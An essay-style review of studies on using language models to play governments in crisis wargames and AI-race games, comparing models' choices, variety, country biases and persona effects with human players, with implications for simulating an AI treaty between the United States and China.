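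The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because in Lamparth and colleagues' game, GPT-4 was also milder than the experts when it gave a decision without a conversation. The other study can't settle much because it covers only one game, and the China team overheard some of the human committee's discussions, which may have affected how that team played. In that game, GPT-4 proposed evacuation plans and a public communications campaign that the committee hadn't considered, and its members said in the debrief that they would often have adopted such ideas.

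### Would Washington cut chip exports?

The best comparison of newer models with human players is *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026). It tests Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Mistral 3 and Qwen 3.5-Plus on four simulations that graduate students at American universities had already played, using the same background material and action menus. The simulations covered the Middle East, the Arctic, a wildfire in the United States, and a trade and security crisis between the United States, China and Taiwan.

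Each group of students played one country or organisation. In every round, the group chose one economic, one security and one diplomatic action, each from a list of three to six. The instructors had rated the severity of every action. The students then discussed what had happened and chose again, except in the wildfire simulation, which had a single round.

In the US–China–Taiwan simulation, which takes place in late 2025, six groups played the United States, China, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The American economic menu had five options, and three of them were cuts to semiconductor exports. These choices come closer to AI competition than anything else in the study, since advanced chips are what China needs to train large models. In the first round, the players chose as follows:

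| Player | Economic choice for the United States | Instructors' severity rating |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Sanction members of the Chinese Communist Party | Low |
| ChatGPT | Sanction members of the Chinese Communist Party | Low |
| Claude, Mistral and Qwen | Press allies to limit trade with China | Low to medium |
| Gemini | Cut chip technology exports by 10 per cent | Medium |
| Grok | Cut chip technology exports by 50 per cent | Medium to high |

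Nobody chose a complete halt, the harshest option. ChatGPT made the same choice as the students, and every other model chose something harsher. A planner who used these models in early 2026 to predict whether Washington would tighten chip controls in such a crisis would have got a prediction of no tightening from four of them, slight tightening from Gemini and drastic tightening from Grok.

The models' choices were closer to the students' on security. The students, Claude and Gemini all sent a ship through the Taiwan Strait to assert freedom of navigation. Mistral and Qwen held exercises with allies, which the instructors had rated equally severe. In diplomacy, the students and Qwen proposed a summit, while ChatGPT and Gemini preferred a phone call to Chinese officials and Grok sent a low-level delegation.

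Solopova and colleagues measured exact agreement, so Gemini's 10 per cent cut and Grok's 50 per cent cut count as equally wrong, although the difference would be enormous for Chinese AI companies. The severity ratings help a little, but they came from the instructors, and the Chinese government might rank the same actions differently.

The menu also limited the answers players could give. All five economic options were hostile, so even a player who wanted an agreement with China had to begin by punishing it. The diplomatic options allowed Washington to lift tariffs, but none offered chips in exchange for limits on AI. The students' combination of sanctions and a summit may therefore reflect the available options as much as their view of American policy.

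### Agreement in the first and second rounds

Across all four simulations, agreement with the students was moderate in the first round and poor in the second:

| Model | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 54% | 33% |
| Claude | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen | 32% | 27% |
| Grok | 25% | 23% |

These percentages are based on only 63 decisions in the first round and 45 in the second. Gemini led ChatGPT by five decisions in the first round, so the ranking is not very reliable.

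A player choosing at random from menus of three to six actions would agree with the students between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. On the American menu for the first round of the Taiwan crisis, the figure would be about 19 per cent. The better models clearly did better than chance in the first round, though Grok may not have. In the second round, no model agreed with the students more than 33 per cent of the time.

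Agreement fell between rounds partly because the wildfire simulation, where it was highest, had no second round. Its 18 decisions raised the first average but weren't included in the second. A more serious problem is that the prompt printed in the paper asks a model for both rounds at once. The students knew the results of the first round when they chose again, whereas a model answering that prompt had to choose without them. Role drift could also have contributed, but this experiment can't separate its effect from that of the missing information. These figures therefore don't show that models become less like people as a crisis develops.

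Solopova and colleagues don't report how often two groups of students agree when they play the same country, so the models' scores can't be compared with a human level of agreement. Gemini's 54 per cent is as good as anyone could expect if two groups playing the United States would agree on only half their choices, but poor if they would agree on 90 per cent.

The models' agreement with one another is easier to interpret. Solopova and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often players disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

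alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For example, if players would disagree on 80 per cent of choices by chance but disagree on only 47 per cent, alpha is 1 − 47/80, or about 0.41. The six models had an alpha of 0.41, and adding the students lowered it to 0.39.

The drop looks trivial partly because the students, as one player among seven, add only six pairs to the 15 among the models. If alpha is treated as an average over pairs, which is roughly right, the students paired with a model would score about 0.34 on average, against 0.41 for two models. So the models resemble one another somewhat more than they resemble the students. Running a treaty game on several models is still a good idea, but if all six agree, the planner doesn't have six independent opinions.

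The models' reasons were more alike than their choices. Solopova and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, sort the explanations into 11 types of argument. For every model, stability and de-escalation was the main argument in 34 to 38 per cent of cases, followed by economic interest and then cooperation with allies and institutions. The researchers place all six models on the cooperative side of their scale and warn that such models may represent adversarial reasoning poorly.

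That warning is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears. The definition of "stability and de-escalation" given to GPT-4o also includes deterrence and the balance of power, which are standard arguments for confronting a rival. The researchers' table lists this category as strategic rather than cooperative, yet they cite its frequency as evidence that the models are cooperative. They also give no equivalent breakdown for the students, who may have explained their choices similarly. And as the export cuts show, a model can use cooperative language while making harsh choices, so planners should give more weight to what a model does than to what it says.

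### What a match with human players is worth

Agreement between models and human players is evidence about the real Chinese government only if those players portrayed China accurately, and none of these studies tests that. The paper by Solopova and colleagues reports choices only for the United States, so readers can't compare how the students and the models played China.

The other games have the same weakness or a worse one. In Lamparth and colleagues' game, every expert and model played the American side, and the researchers wrote China's two possible reactions in advance. At George Mason, American staff played China, and Jaffer and Jones themselves raise the possibility of mirror imaging, which means assuming that an opponent thinks as you do.

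Agreement would be stronger evidence if the people and the models had learned about China separately. In Solopova and colleagues' study, both received the same country profiles and had probably already absorbed much of the same English-language commentary. If this commentary exaggerates how much Beijing cares about sovereignty relative to, say, economic growth, students and models will make the same mistake and their agreement score will rise. The prompt also casts the model as an analyst at a big global think tank and has it decide for every country in the simulation, so the model, like the students, produces an outside analyst's guess about China.

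Planners who want to rehearse a crisis can't usually invite the other side's leaders, so they already ask outside experts to play them. League and Dawson (2026) argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that AI players should be held to the standard of human play, not perfection. If planners accept an American expert in the role of the Chinese government, it seems unfair to reject a model that would make the same moves for a fraction of the cost.

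The reply is right about replacing the expert. A model that reliably matched China specialists would be very useful, and it would deserve about as much trust as they do when they play China, but no more. League and Dawson similarly say that comparing models with people shows whether the models play like people but doesn't validate the models' moves.

The models in these studies don't yet meet even that standard. GPT-4o differed detectably from the experts on more than half of the actions, and even the best of the newer models matched the students on only about half of the choices in the first round and a third in the second. The students are also a poor substitute for experts, since they prepared with a short presentation and some reading. A current model might do much better than these did, but that would need to be tested.

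Forty-eight human teams have different quirks, some of which cancel out, but eighty games with GPT-4 all share the same ones. League and Dawson point out that more runs therefore only measure the same bias more precisely. Human players can also explain their decisions afterwards, and an agreement score doesn't capture these explanations. Panda and Reddie consider the debrief essential because much of a wargame's value lies in how and why people reached a decision, including professional knowledge that they might never mention in an interview.

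Experts may be more useful for judging a model's play than as a benchmark for it. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game in November 2025 in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 military representatives from 12 NATO countries. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. When Norway tried to board it, ChatGPT sent armed coast guard ships, protested at the United Nations, stopped Arctic oil exports, released staged footage and ordered deniable underwater operations. The NATO players recognised this mixture of legal claims and deniable pressure as typically Russian.

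They and four outside specialists on Russia also identified what was missing. ChatGPT never made a nuclear threat, never had Putin contact another leader privately, and never overreacted to a slight. Its Russia had no supply problems or corruption. It also offered Poland better terms on liquefied gas, which Russia doesn't sell to Poland. A designer can learn what to fix from comments like these, but not from a score of 54 per cent.

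Wolfe acknowledges that the experts judged plausibility and that accuracy remains hard to validate. The caution they noticed may also have come from the designers' prompt, which penalised escalation and gave no guidance on Putin's personal style. The experts could compare ChatGPT with decades of Russian behaviour in crises, but specialists on China have no record of Beijing responding to a limit on AI training. They could still notice if a simulated Beijing offered something China doesn't have.

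A better study of the MIRI draft would give the same briefing to several teams of American specialists on China, several teams of Chinese scholars or former officials, and a set of current models. The Chinese participants would also be playing a role, and they might not speak freely. But the spread within each group would show how much people normally agree, and the gap between the groups would show where American views of Beijing differ from those formed in China. If the models' answers matched the Americans' wherever the two groups disagreed, a planner could use the models in place of an American expert and would know which of their answers about Beijing to distrust.

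## Models and people in a simplified AI race

Crisis games rarely involve enough people to show how widely human players differ, so a much simpler game is useful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had hundreds of people play an AI race in pairs. They then worked with researchers in Vietnam on *Humans Are More Diverse*, which ran seven language models through the same race.

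### The rules

Two players each run a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, both choose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each round also pays a few points:

| Your choice | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasts at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one. It lasts nine rounds on average, and no player knows which round will be the last. The company that has moved furthest wins a prize of 100 points, and if two companies tie, they split it.

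Unsafe choices build up the risk of a setback, which wipes out everything a player has earned, including the prize:

*q* = *p*ₘₐₓ × (unsafe rounds ÷ all rounds)

Here *q* is the chance of a setback and *p*ₘₐₓ is the maximum risk, which is 0.10, 0.60 or 0.90 and stays fixed for the whole race. With a maximum of 0.60, a player who chose Unsafe in three rounds out of nine has a 20 per cent chance of a setback. Only the winner faces this risk, or both players if they tie. A loser keeps its round payments no matter how often it chose Unsafe.

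### Nine rounds, worked through

Two players who always choose Safe will tie. Each gets 9 × 1 = 9 points from the rounds plus half the prize, for a total of 59.

If one of them chooses Unsafe throughout instead, it collects 9 × 2.4 = 21.6 points and the whole prize, or 121.6, provided that it escapes a setback. Its expected score is therefore 121.6 × (1 − *p*ₘₐₓ). The safe player gets only 9 × 0.6 = 5.4. Two players who always choose Unsafe tie on 68 points each before the risk. The expected scores are:

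| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 0.60 | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 0.90 | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At a maximum risk of 0.10, Unsafe is the better plan whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones. At 0.60 and 0.90, a player does best by matching its rival. Both players being safe and both being unsafe are therefore stable outcomes, although the safe one is worth far more to each player. Being unsafe is the better choice against a safe rival only when the maximum risk is below about 0.515, and against an unsafe rival only when it is below about 0.921.

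These figures assume that each player sticks to one plan, which makes safety look more secure than it is. A player who chooses Unsafe once and Safe eight times beats an always-safe rival by half a step. Even at a maximum risk of 0.90, that player has only a 10 per cent chance of a setback, and so expects 0.9 × 110.4 = 99.4 points instead of 59. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore find that unconditional safety is not stable at any of the three risk levels once players can react to each other.

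Because only winners face the risk, losing can be worth more than winning. Suppose the maximum risk is 0.90 and one player starts with Safe, then copies a rival who always chooses Unsafe. The copying player finishes half a step behind and keeps 0.6 + 8 × 2 = 16.6 points for certain, while the winner's expected score is only 11.8. At this risk level, the stable plan is to start safe and then copy the rival, whereas at the two lower levels the stable plans start unsafe.

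### How people played

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. The prize was worth £2. From the second round onwards, people chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 0.10, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 0.60 or 0.90. Raising the maximum risk from 0.60 to 0.90 made no detectable difference, even though it cut the expected reward for exploiting a safe rival from 48.6 points to 12.2.

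People's taste for risk, which the researchers measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their play either. (Models are very different here, since describing a company's executive as bold or cautious can swamp the payoffs.)

The rival's previous move was the best predictor of whether a player chose Safe or Unsafe. In the simpler versions of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one further ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was only just significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect of being ahead was in the opposite direction. The researchers looked for these patterns only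 after their planned tests found nothing, so even the result about the rival's previous move needs to be replicated.

### Seven models and 340 people

For the comparison with models, the researchers took 60 trajectories from each of seven models, with copies of the same model playing each other. They sorted people into four types by their first move, how often they chose Unsafe, how they reacted to the rival and to their own position, and how far they repeated themselves. They then assigned each model trajectory to the nearest type:

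| Player | Unsafe, first five rounds | Cautious starter | Aggressive starter | Catch-up | Persister |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 39% | 50% | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 78% | 21% | 2% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 52% | 33% | 3% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 2% | 78% | 20% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 0% | 77% | 23% | 0% |
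| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 0% | 83% | 17% | 0% |

The four types are a rough sorting, as the researchers acknowledge, but the differences between the rows are large.

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54 per cent of the time, closest to the human average of 56 per cent, but it would be a poor stand-in for people because its moves seem to depend on different information. The researchers trained a statistical predictor on each population's moves and measured how much it relied on each piece of information. The rival's previous move accounted for 48 per cent of the weight for people but only 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5, at 51 per cent, was much closer to people on this measure, but it chose Unsafe less than half as often as they did. These weights are only a rough guide, because the predictor for people did not do much better than guessing.

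Claude Opus 5's average of 33 per cent Unsafe choices is misleading in another way, because hardly any of its races looked like the average. The model chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest, and the average implies that it almost never did so at the middle level either. These choices are sensible by the arithmetic above, and they followed the payoffs much more closely than people's choices did.

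A model can therefore play well and still be a poor stand-in for people. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports that, in other games, Gemini 2.5 Pro modelled its opponents in a more sophisticated way than people do. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) collects studies in which models were fairer, more cooperative or closer to the theoretical solution than people. If that tendency continues, more capable models could be worse at imitating human players by default, though a good role prompt might correct some of this.

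The researchers also used a clustering program to group 760 trajectories without deciding in advance what to look for. Each trajectory consisted of a player's moves, the rival's moves and the gap between them over five rounds. The program found eleven common patterns, all of which occurred among people. All of Claude Opus 5's trajectories fell into two patterns, as did 93 per cent of Claude Sonnet 5's, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. But about half of GPT-5.4-nano's trajectories matched no common pattern.

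At each risk level, individual people's overall rates also varied widely, from almost always safe to almost always unsafe, while each model mostly stayed within its own fairly narrow range.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because it sets 340 different people against 60 trajectories from a single model, and one person who played 60 times would probably look repetitive too. People also supplied nearly half of the trajectories, so every pattern was more likely to appear among them. A fairer test would draw equal numbers from each group. But a planner who runs a treaty game a hundred times with one model is doing what the researchers did, and should expect the same narrow range of behavior.

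### Did the models understand the game?

A legal move doesn't show that a player has followed the race. The researchers therefore tested comprehension directly, but only in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that is old by now and isn't one of the seven. Across 685 answers, its accuracy depended heavily on the kind of question:

| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
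| Recall a rule | 97.4% |
| Work out the final score | 53.3% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37.0% |
| Update the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

Qwen often lost track of who was ahead and by how much, which a player needs to know to react to a rival. A researcher who checked only its knowledge of the rules would have missed this problem, because it knew them almost perfectly.

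The presentation of the game also affected how Qwen played. When the researchers gave it a card showing what each combination of moves would do to its payoff, progress and risk in the current round, its rate of unsafe play rose from 52.0 to 60.8 per cent. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the size of this effect is doubtful.

In another test, the researchers replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q and presented the game through eight different stories. When P meant Safe, six of the stories changed how Qwen played compared with an abstract version of the game, by up to 34 percentage points over a whole race, but none did when Q meant Safe, even though the rules and payoffs were the same. The researchers are cautious about this result because the assignment of letters wasn't fully separated from the order of the runs, and because Qwen failed the comprehension test for this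 version, updating the state correctly only 12.5 per cent of the time.

These results don't show that the seven commercial models were confused. Claude Opus 5 responded sharply to risk, which suggests that it understood the stakes well. GPT-5.4-nano is harder to interpret, because its unsafe rate was 58 per cent at the lowest risk, 50 per cent at the middle level and 57 per cent at the highest. It may have understood the risk and ignored it, or it may not have followed the game at all, and we can't tell which from its moves alone.

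The findings on narrow behaviour cover seven recent commercial models. Two are from Anthropic's larger families, but the other five are small, cheap versions, and none is among the strongest models of late 2026. Anyone who builds a treaty game with a newer model could run a similar audit with little effort. After a few turns, they could ask the model playing Beijing how many undeclared chips the inspectors have found and how many months remain before a withdrawal takes effect. If the answers are wrong, the model's next move is poor evidence of how it would act in the situation the game describes.

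### Companies are not states

Some features of this race do apply to governments. Both sides gain from speed, neither knows when the race will end, and each can respond to what the other just did. The habit of answering one unsafe move with another is also a plausible worry for a treaty, since one discovered violation could lead to more.

The risk works very differently, however. A company that loses this race is safe from the setback, while a country that loses a race to build dangerous AI may suffer the catastrophe along with the winner. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model this case. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, and if either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*. Restraint by both is stable if

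(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) < *c*

where *A* is the value of finishing first, *B* is the value of finishing second, and *x* is the chance that a country at the baseline pace still beats an accelerating rival. Suppose that first place is worth 100, second place 20, and *x* is 0.3. Accelerating alone then gains a country 0.2 × 80 = 16, so two countries can hold back together if they put the shared cost above 16.

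But if the rival is already accelerating, a country loses *c* whatever it does, so *c* drops out of the comparison and the country should accelerate too, however large the disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) builds a theory of AI races on this cancellation and concludes that a bigger catastrophe doesn't deter countries once a race is under way. In the company game, however, a company does better by dropping half a step behind if the risk is large enough. A model that learned from that game to hang back when the risk is large would have learned something false for states.

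The company game's prize may not apply to countries either. The loser in that game gets none of the 100 points, but Abraham and colleagues give the second country a positive payoff, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether winning would bring complete domination over the losers. Restraint becomes easier as the gap between the payoffs for first and second place shrinks.

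The company game also leaves out most of the problems a treaty has to address. After every round, each player sees the rival's choice and accumulated risk, which is equivalent to effortless and perfect inspection. Abraham and colleagues argue that cooperation depends on whether countries can verify each other's conduct, so leaving out the difficulty of verification is a large omission. The players also can't talk, sign agreements or attack each other, whereas Root's model of the race between the United States and China includes sabotage and preemptive strikes.

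When three, four or five copies of GPT-5.4-nano raced, they chose Unsafe between 84 and 87 per cent of the time, far above the model's rate in pairs. The payoffs and the prompt also changed with the number of players, so the extra rivals may not be the cause of the higher rate. The human data cover only pairs, and a model that matches people in a two-player game may not match them in a larger one.

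### The response that never appears

The loss of variety is the most important result for simulating states, because a correct average can hide it. Suppose simulated governments break a treaty in half of all rounds. Every government might cheat every other round, or half might always cheat while the rest never do. The average is the same, but inspectors would have to watch every government in the first case, while in the second they could concentrate on those that always cheat.

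A planner has reason to want a range of behaviour from a model playing Beijing, even though a real government is a single actor, because the planner doesn't know how Beijing will act. Different leaders or ministries might win the argument, and a discovered violation might lead to a quiet complaint one year and a walkout the next. A model that always gives the most typical reply prepares the planner for only one of these possibilities.

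Less common replies are often the ones that could break a treaty. If there is a 5 per cent chance that Beijing would leave the treaty after an intrusive inspection, a model with the same tendency would almost certainly produce at least one walkout in a hundred games. A model without it would produce none in ten thousand, which a planner could easily mistake for evidence that the treaty is robust. In the company race, about 6 per cent of people were persisters, but five of the seven models produced none.

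*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested one remedy, raising the temperature, on small Qwen models in two standard economic games. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. Raising it spread the choices out around the model's usual one but didn't reproduce the distinct kinds of reasoning found among people. Combining runs with different models, prompts and settings worked better, raising a measure of spread from 0.109 to 0.179, compared with 0.200 for people.

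Teo also found that in a game where players repeatedly contribute to a common pot, people gave less and less as the rounds went by, while the models' contributions on average stayed level or rose. If larger models behave similarly, simulated signatories might keep cooperating long after real ones would have stopped, which could make a treaty look more durable than it would be.

Using several models can suggest responses that a single model would miss, but there is no natural way to weight them. The seven models in the company race chose Unsafe about 51 per cent of the time on average, close to the human 56 per cent. That closeness is a coincidence that depends on which models the researchers included, and dropping two of the Gemini models would lower the average to about 40 per cent. The proportions from a pool of models are therefore no more reliable as a forecast than a single model's.

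If no model produces a particular response, a planner can write it into the scenario. For example, the game could open just after Beijing has expelled the inspectors, and the players would have to deal with it. This would test whether the treaty's procedures could cope with an expulsion, but it wouldn't estimate how likely one is.

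## Country and leader roles, and the stereotypes they call up

Unlike the companies in that race, the players in a treaty game have nationalities. A model told "You are the government of China" draws on whatever appeared most often alongside the word "China" in its training data, while the planner who wrote the prompt expects it to draw on Beijing's doctrine, history, interests and negotiating habits. A short role prompt does little to change this, so common claims about Beijing tend to crowd out rare or recent ones.

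*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) studied how naming a country in the prompt changes a model's internal activity and its answers. It tested three fairly small open models on 9,261 scenarios about everyday customs in 75 countries, such as whether an Indonesian host should open a present in front of the guest (the custom is to wait). With no country in the prompt, the models behaved roughly as if they were in the United States, and naming the United States changed their internal activity less than naming any other country. Naming the right country raised the share of free-text answers that fitted local custom by 15 to 23 percentage points, to between 58 and 75 per cent, so the name does draw out real knowledge of the country's customs.

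The researchers then added a false statement about the country's customs. Correct answers fell to between 16 and 43 per cent, lower than with no country in the prompt. When the researchers blocked the false sentence inside two of the models, correct answers returned to about their earlier level, so the models still had the right information. The country's name also made the models more likely to follow true statements about unfamiliar customs. A designer who writes "Chinese officials never admit foreign inspectors" may therefore determine the model's answer in advance, whether or not the sentence is true.

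### The same crisis under different flags

The most direct way to find out how a country's name affects a model's answers is to change the country and keep the situation fixed. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) did this in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*. Experts wrote 400 scenarios about military escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, with placeholders for the states. Filling the placeholders with real countries produced 66,473 multiple-choice questions, which the team put to seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Chinese model Qwen2 72B.

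When the only options were to use force or not, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half of the time, but no model did so for China, Russia or India. The models tended to recommend less intervention to China and Russia. They recommended cooperation to all five countries more than 75 per cent of the time, though generally a little less often to China, Russia and India.

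Later versions of the benchmark showed the same pattern. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the Washington think tank that built the benchmark with the company Scale AI, added DeepSeek-V3 in 2025. According to its *Hawkish AI?*, every model gave more hawkish advice to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia and China. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark*, again report country-specific biases in all eight models.

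The opponents may explain part of the difference, so it doesn't necessarily mean that models associate the United States with aggression. In one scenario about a disputed border treaty, the United States faces Mexico while China faces Russia, and even an impartial adviser might expect force to work better against Mexico. Jensen and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the scenarios that all five countries shared and got much the same results. That is reassuring, but two countries can face different opponents in the same scenario.

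The questions also asked for advice, in the form "How should [Actor A] respond?" A model might advise Russia not to invade a neighbour simply because invading neighbours is wrong. Its answer would then say little about how it would play the Russian government. Planners who want to simulate a rival should be careful with these results for that reason, even though people often describe them as showing how models behave "as" the United States or China. (All the prompts were in English, and *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a study of a game about Greenland, suggests that the language could matter as well.)

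### From conventional force to nuclear weapons

The same team later found a very different order. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put 151 nuclear scenarios to eight newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. They asked every question five times, for about 380,000 answers. The nine nuclear-armed states compare as follows, averaged over the models:

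| State advised | Nuclear threat or use in a crisis | Refusal to cooperate on arms control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 10% | 60% |
| India | 11% | 74% |
| Israel | 11% | 81% |
| China | 12% | 63% |
| Britain | 14% | 59% |
| France | 17% | 65% |
| Russia | 17% | 65% |
| Pakistan | 20% | 75% |
| North Korea | 31% | 82% |

The United States had received some of the most forceful advice in the earlier benchmark, but now received the fewest nuclear recommendations. The two results don't strictly conflict, since the models, scenarios and weapons all changed. But they don't support the claim that models simply play America as aggressive, or North Korea as more dangerous in every respect.

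Some of these differences may reflect the models' knowledge of countries' actual nuclear policies. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. China has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, and in a sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned this policy. Even so, the models chose nuclear options slightly more often for China than for the United States, which has made no such pledge. Jensen and colleagues decline to call any of the differences a bias, because that would require a neutral standard of how each state should act.

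In the arms-control column, which is the closest to a treaty on AI, the average refusal rates for the United States and China are almost the same, but the models differ. All four Chinese models (DeepSeek, ERNIE, GLM and Qwen) refused more often for China than for the United States. Claude, Gemini and Llama did the opposite, and GPT-5.2 barely distinguished between the two. GLM refused 92 per cent of the time for China and 77 per cent for the United States, while Gemini refused 75 per cent of the time for China and 86 per cent for the United States. Eight models are too few to explain the split, but a planner who tested only one could mistake its behaviour for a fact about the two governments.

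The refusal rates are probably also too high, because the models could only choose to cooperate or not. When the researchers reran a small sample with "None of the above" as an extra option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Real governments usually answer treaty proposals this way too, so a test that offers only "sign" and "refuse" could count a conditional yes as a no.

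Results like these also go out of date quickly. In May 2026, CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* described an earlier version of the nuclear study, in which DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10 per cent of the time. In the later version, DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in less than 1 per cent of its answers, though it recommended nuclear threats in about 20 per cent.

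### Personas and payoffs

Most role prompts give the state's goals as well as its name, and those goals can conflict with the incentives in the scenario. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) tested this with a game about environmental policy. An industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen each choose between a green action and a selfish or passive one. For example, the industrialist can produce cleanly or pollute, and the government can regulate or not.

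The game has 53 scenarios. In 41 of them, it is stable for everyone to choose the green action. In the other 12, the stable outcome is for everyone to choose the non-green action. One of those 12 has a trade embargo that makes clean production impossible. The researchers ran every scenario with and without personas, which are short descriptions of each player's identity and motives. They either showed the players all the payoffs or left them to infer the incentives from a story.

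With personas, the models almost never reached the stable outcome in the 12 polluting scenarios, even with every payoff visible. Without personas and with the payoffs visible, Qwen2.5-32B reached it in 90 per cent of runs and Qwen2.5-7B in 65 per cent. The designer's choice of whether to use personas therefore changed the result by up to 90 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B never reached the outcome under any conditions. All four models were small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so today's leading models may not react as strongly.

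Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that personas suppress attention to payoffs. They may be right, but removing the personas while the payoffs stayed hidden changed nothing in these scenarios, which suggests that the models already tended to make green choices. The prompt without personas also included an instruction to act strategically, which could account for some of the increase. All four players have to make the matching choice, so one activist who insists on campaigning brings the success rate to zero even if the other three follow their payoffs.

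The activist may not be making a mistake, since someone who cares about the environment may well give up points to protect it. The designer gave the model two incompatible accounts of what the activist wants, a written description and a point score, and the model followed the description.

The same thing could easily happen in a treaty game. Suppose the prompt tells China to value control and the United States to value primacy. The planner then offers the simulated Beijing larger and larger concessions, such as access to advanced chips or a longer notice period, in exchange for admitting inspectors. If Beijing refuses every offer, the planner may conclude that no offer would work, when Beijing refused because the prompt told it to value control.

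Neither "control" nor "primacy" implies a clear position on a treaty. A government that values control has a reason to keep foreign inspectors out, but it also has a reason to fear an AI that nobody can control. A government that values primacy might reject the MIRI draft because it gives up the American lead, or accept it because it limits a rival that is catching up. The model will probably follow whichever reading is more familiar. The planner can test the word's effect by rerunning the same series of offers without it. If better offers change Beijing's answer only when the word is missing, the word caused the refusal.

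Small changes in wording also affect outcomes. Manoranjan and Gaikwad tried seven versions of the personas, and scenarios produced more than two different outcomes on average. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) reports a similar result for simulated social networks, where persona instructions polarised the network more than demographic labels did. Designers should probably pay more attention to how a persona describes China's goals than to the country label itself.

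### Knowing a role and acting on it

A detailed persona may still change fewer decisions than it seems to. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stopped 40 stories partway through and had six models play the characters from there. They compared 3,846 of the characters' decisions with what the same model did without the persona, when it had only the character's name, location and factual memories.

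The persona changed how hard the character pushed in fewer than one decision in five. About three-quarters of the time, the model's default already fit the persona. In one decision in six, the model's default was to hold back where the persona called for pressing on. Only seven of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved, and the most common ending was a standstill in which everyone kept their aims and waited.

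The models could still identify their roles when researchers interviewed the characters during the story, with average scores ranging from 87 to 96 out of 100. But these scores didn't predict how much a persona affected the character's choices. A simulated Chinese government could likewise describe its red lines perfectly and then do nothing when Washington crossed one.

These results are more consistent with those of the environmental game than they first appear. The personas in that game mostly kept the models at their green default, and these personas seldom moved the models far from a cautious one. However, fictional characters are only a loose analogy for governments, and when a persona called for a serious transgression, such as using force or deception, five of the six models usually followed it.

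### How to measure a caricature

The best-known measure of caricature comes from Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, who studied simulated people. They define a caricature as a portrayal that makes its subject easy to recognise by exaggerating the subject's typical features, at the expense of the topic. Applied to a state, their method would need three sets of text:

- an unnamed government discussing chip inspections
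- the Chinese government talking about nothing in particular
- the Chinese government discussing chip inspections

The first step is to train a simple classifier to distinguish the third set from the first. If it can't, the name has added nothing noticeable and there is no caricature. If it can, the second step is to find words that are typical of the role and words that are typical of the topic, and to score every text by how close it lies to the role's words. The measure of exaggeration is then

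exaggeration = (*s* − *s*ₜ) ÷ (*s*ᵣ − *s*ₜ)

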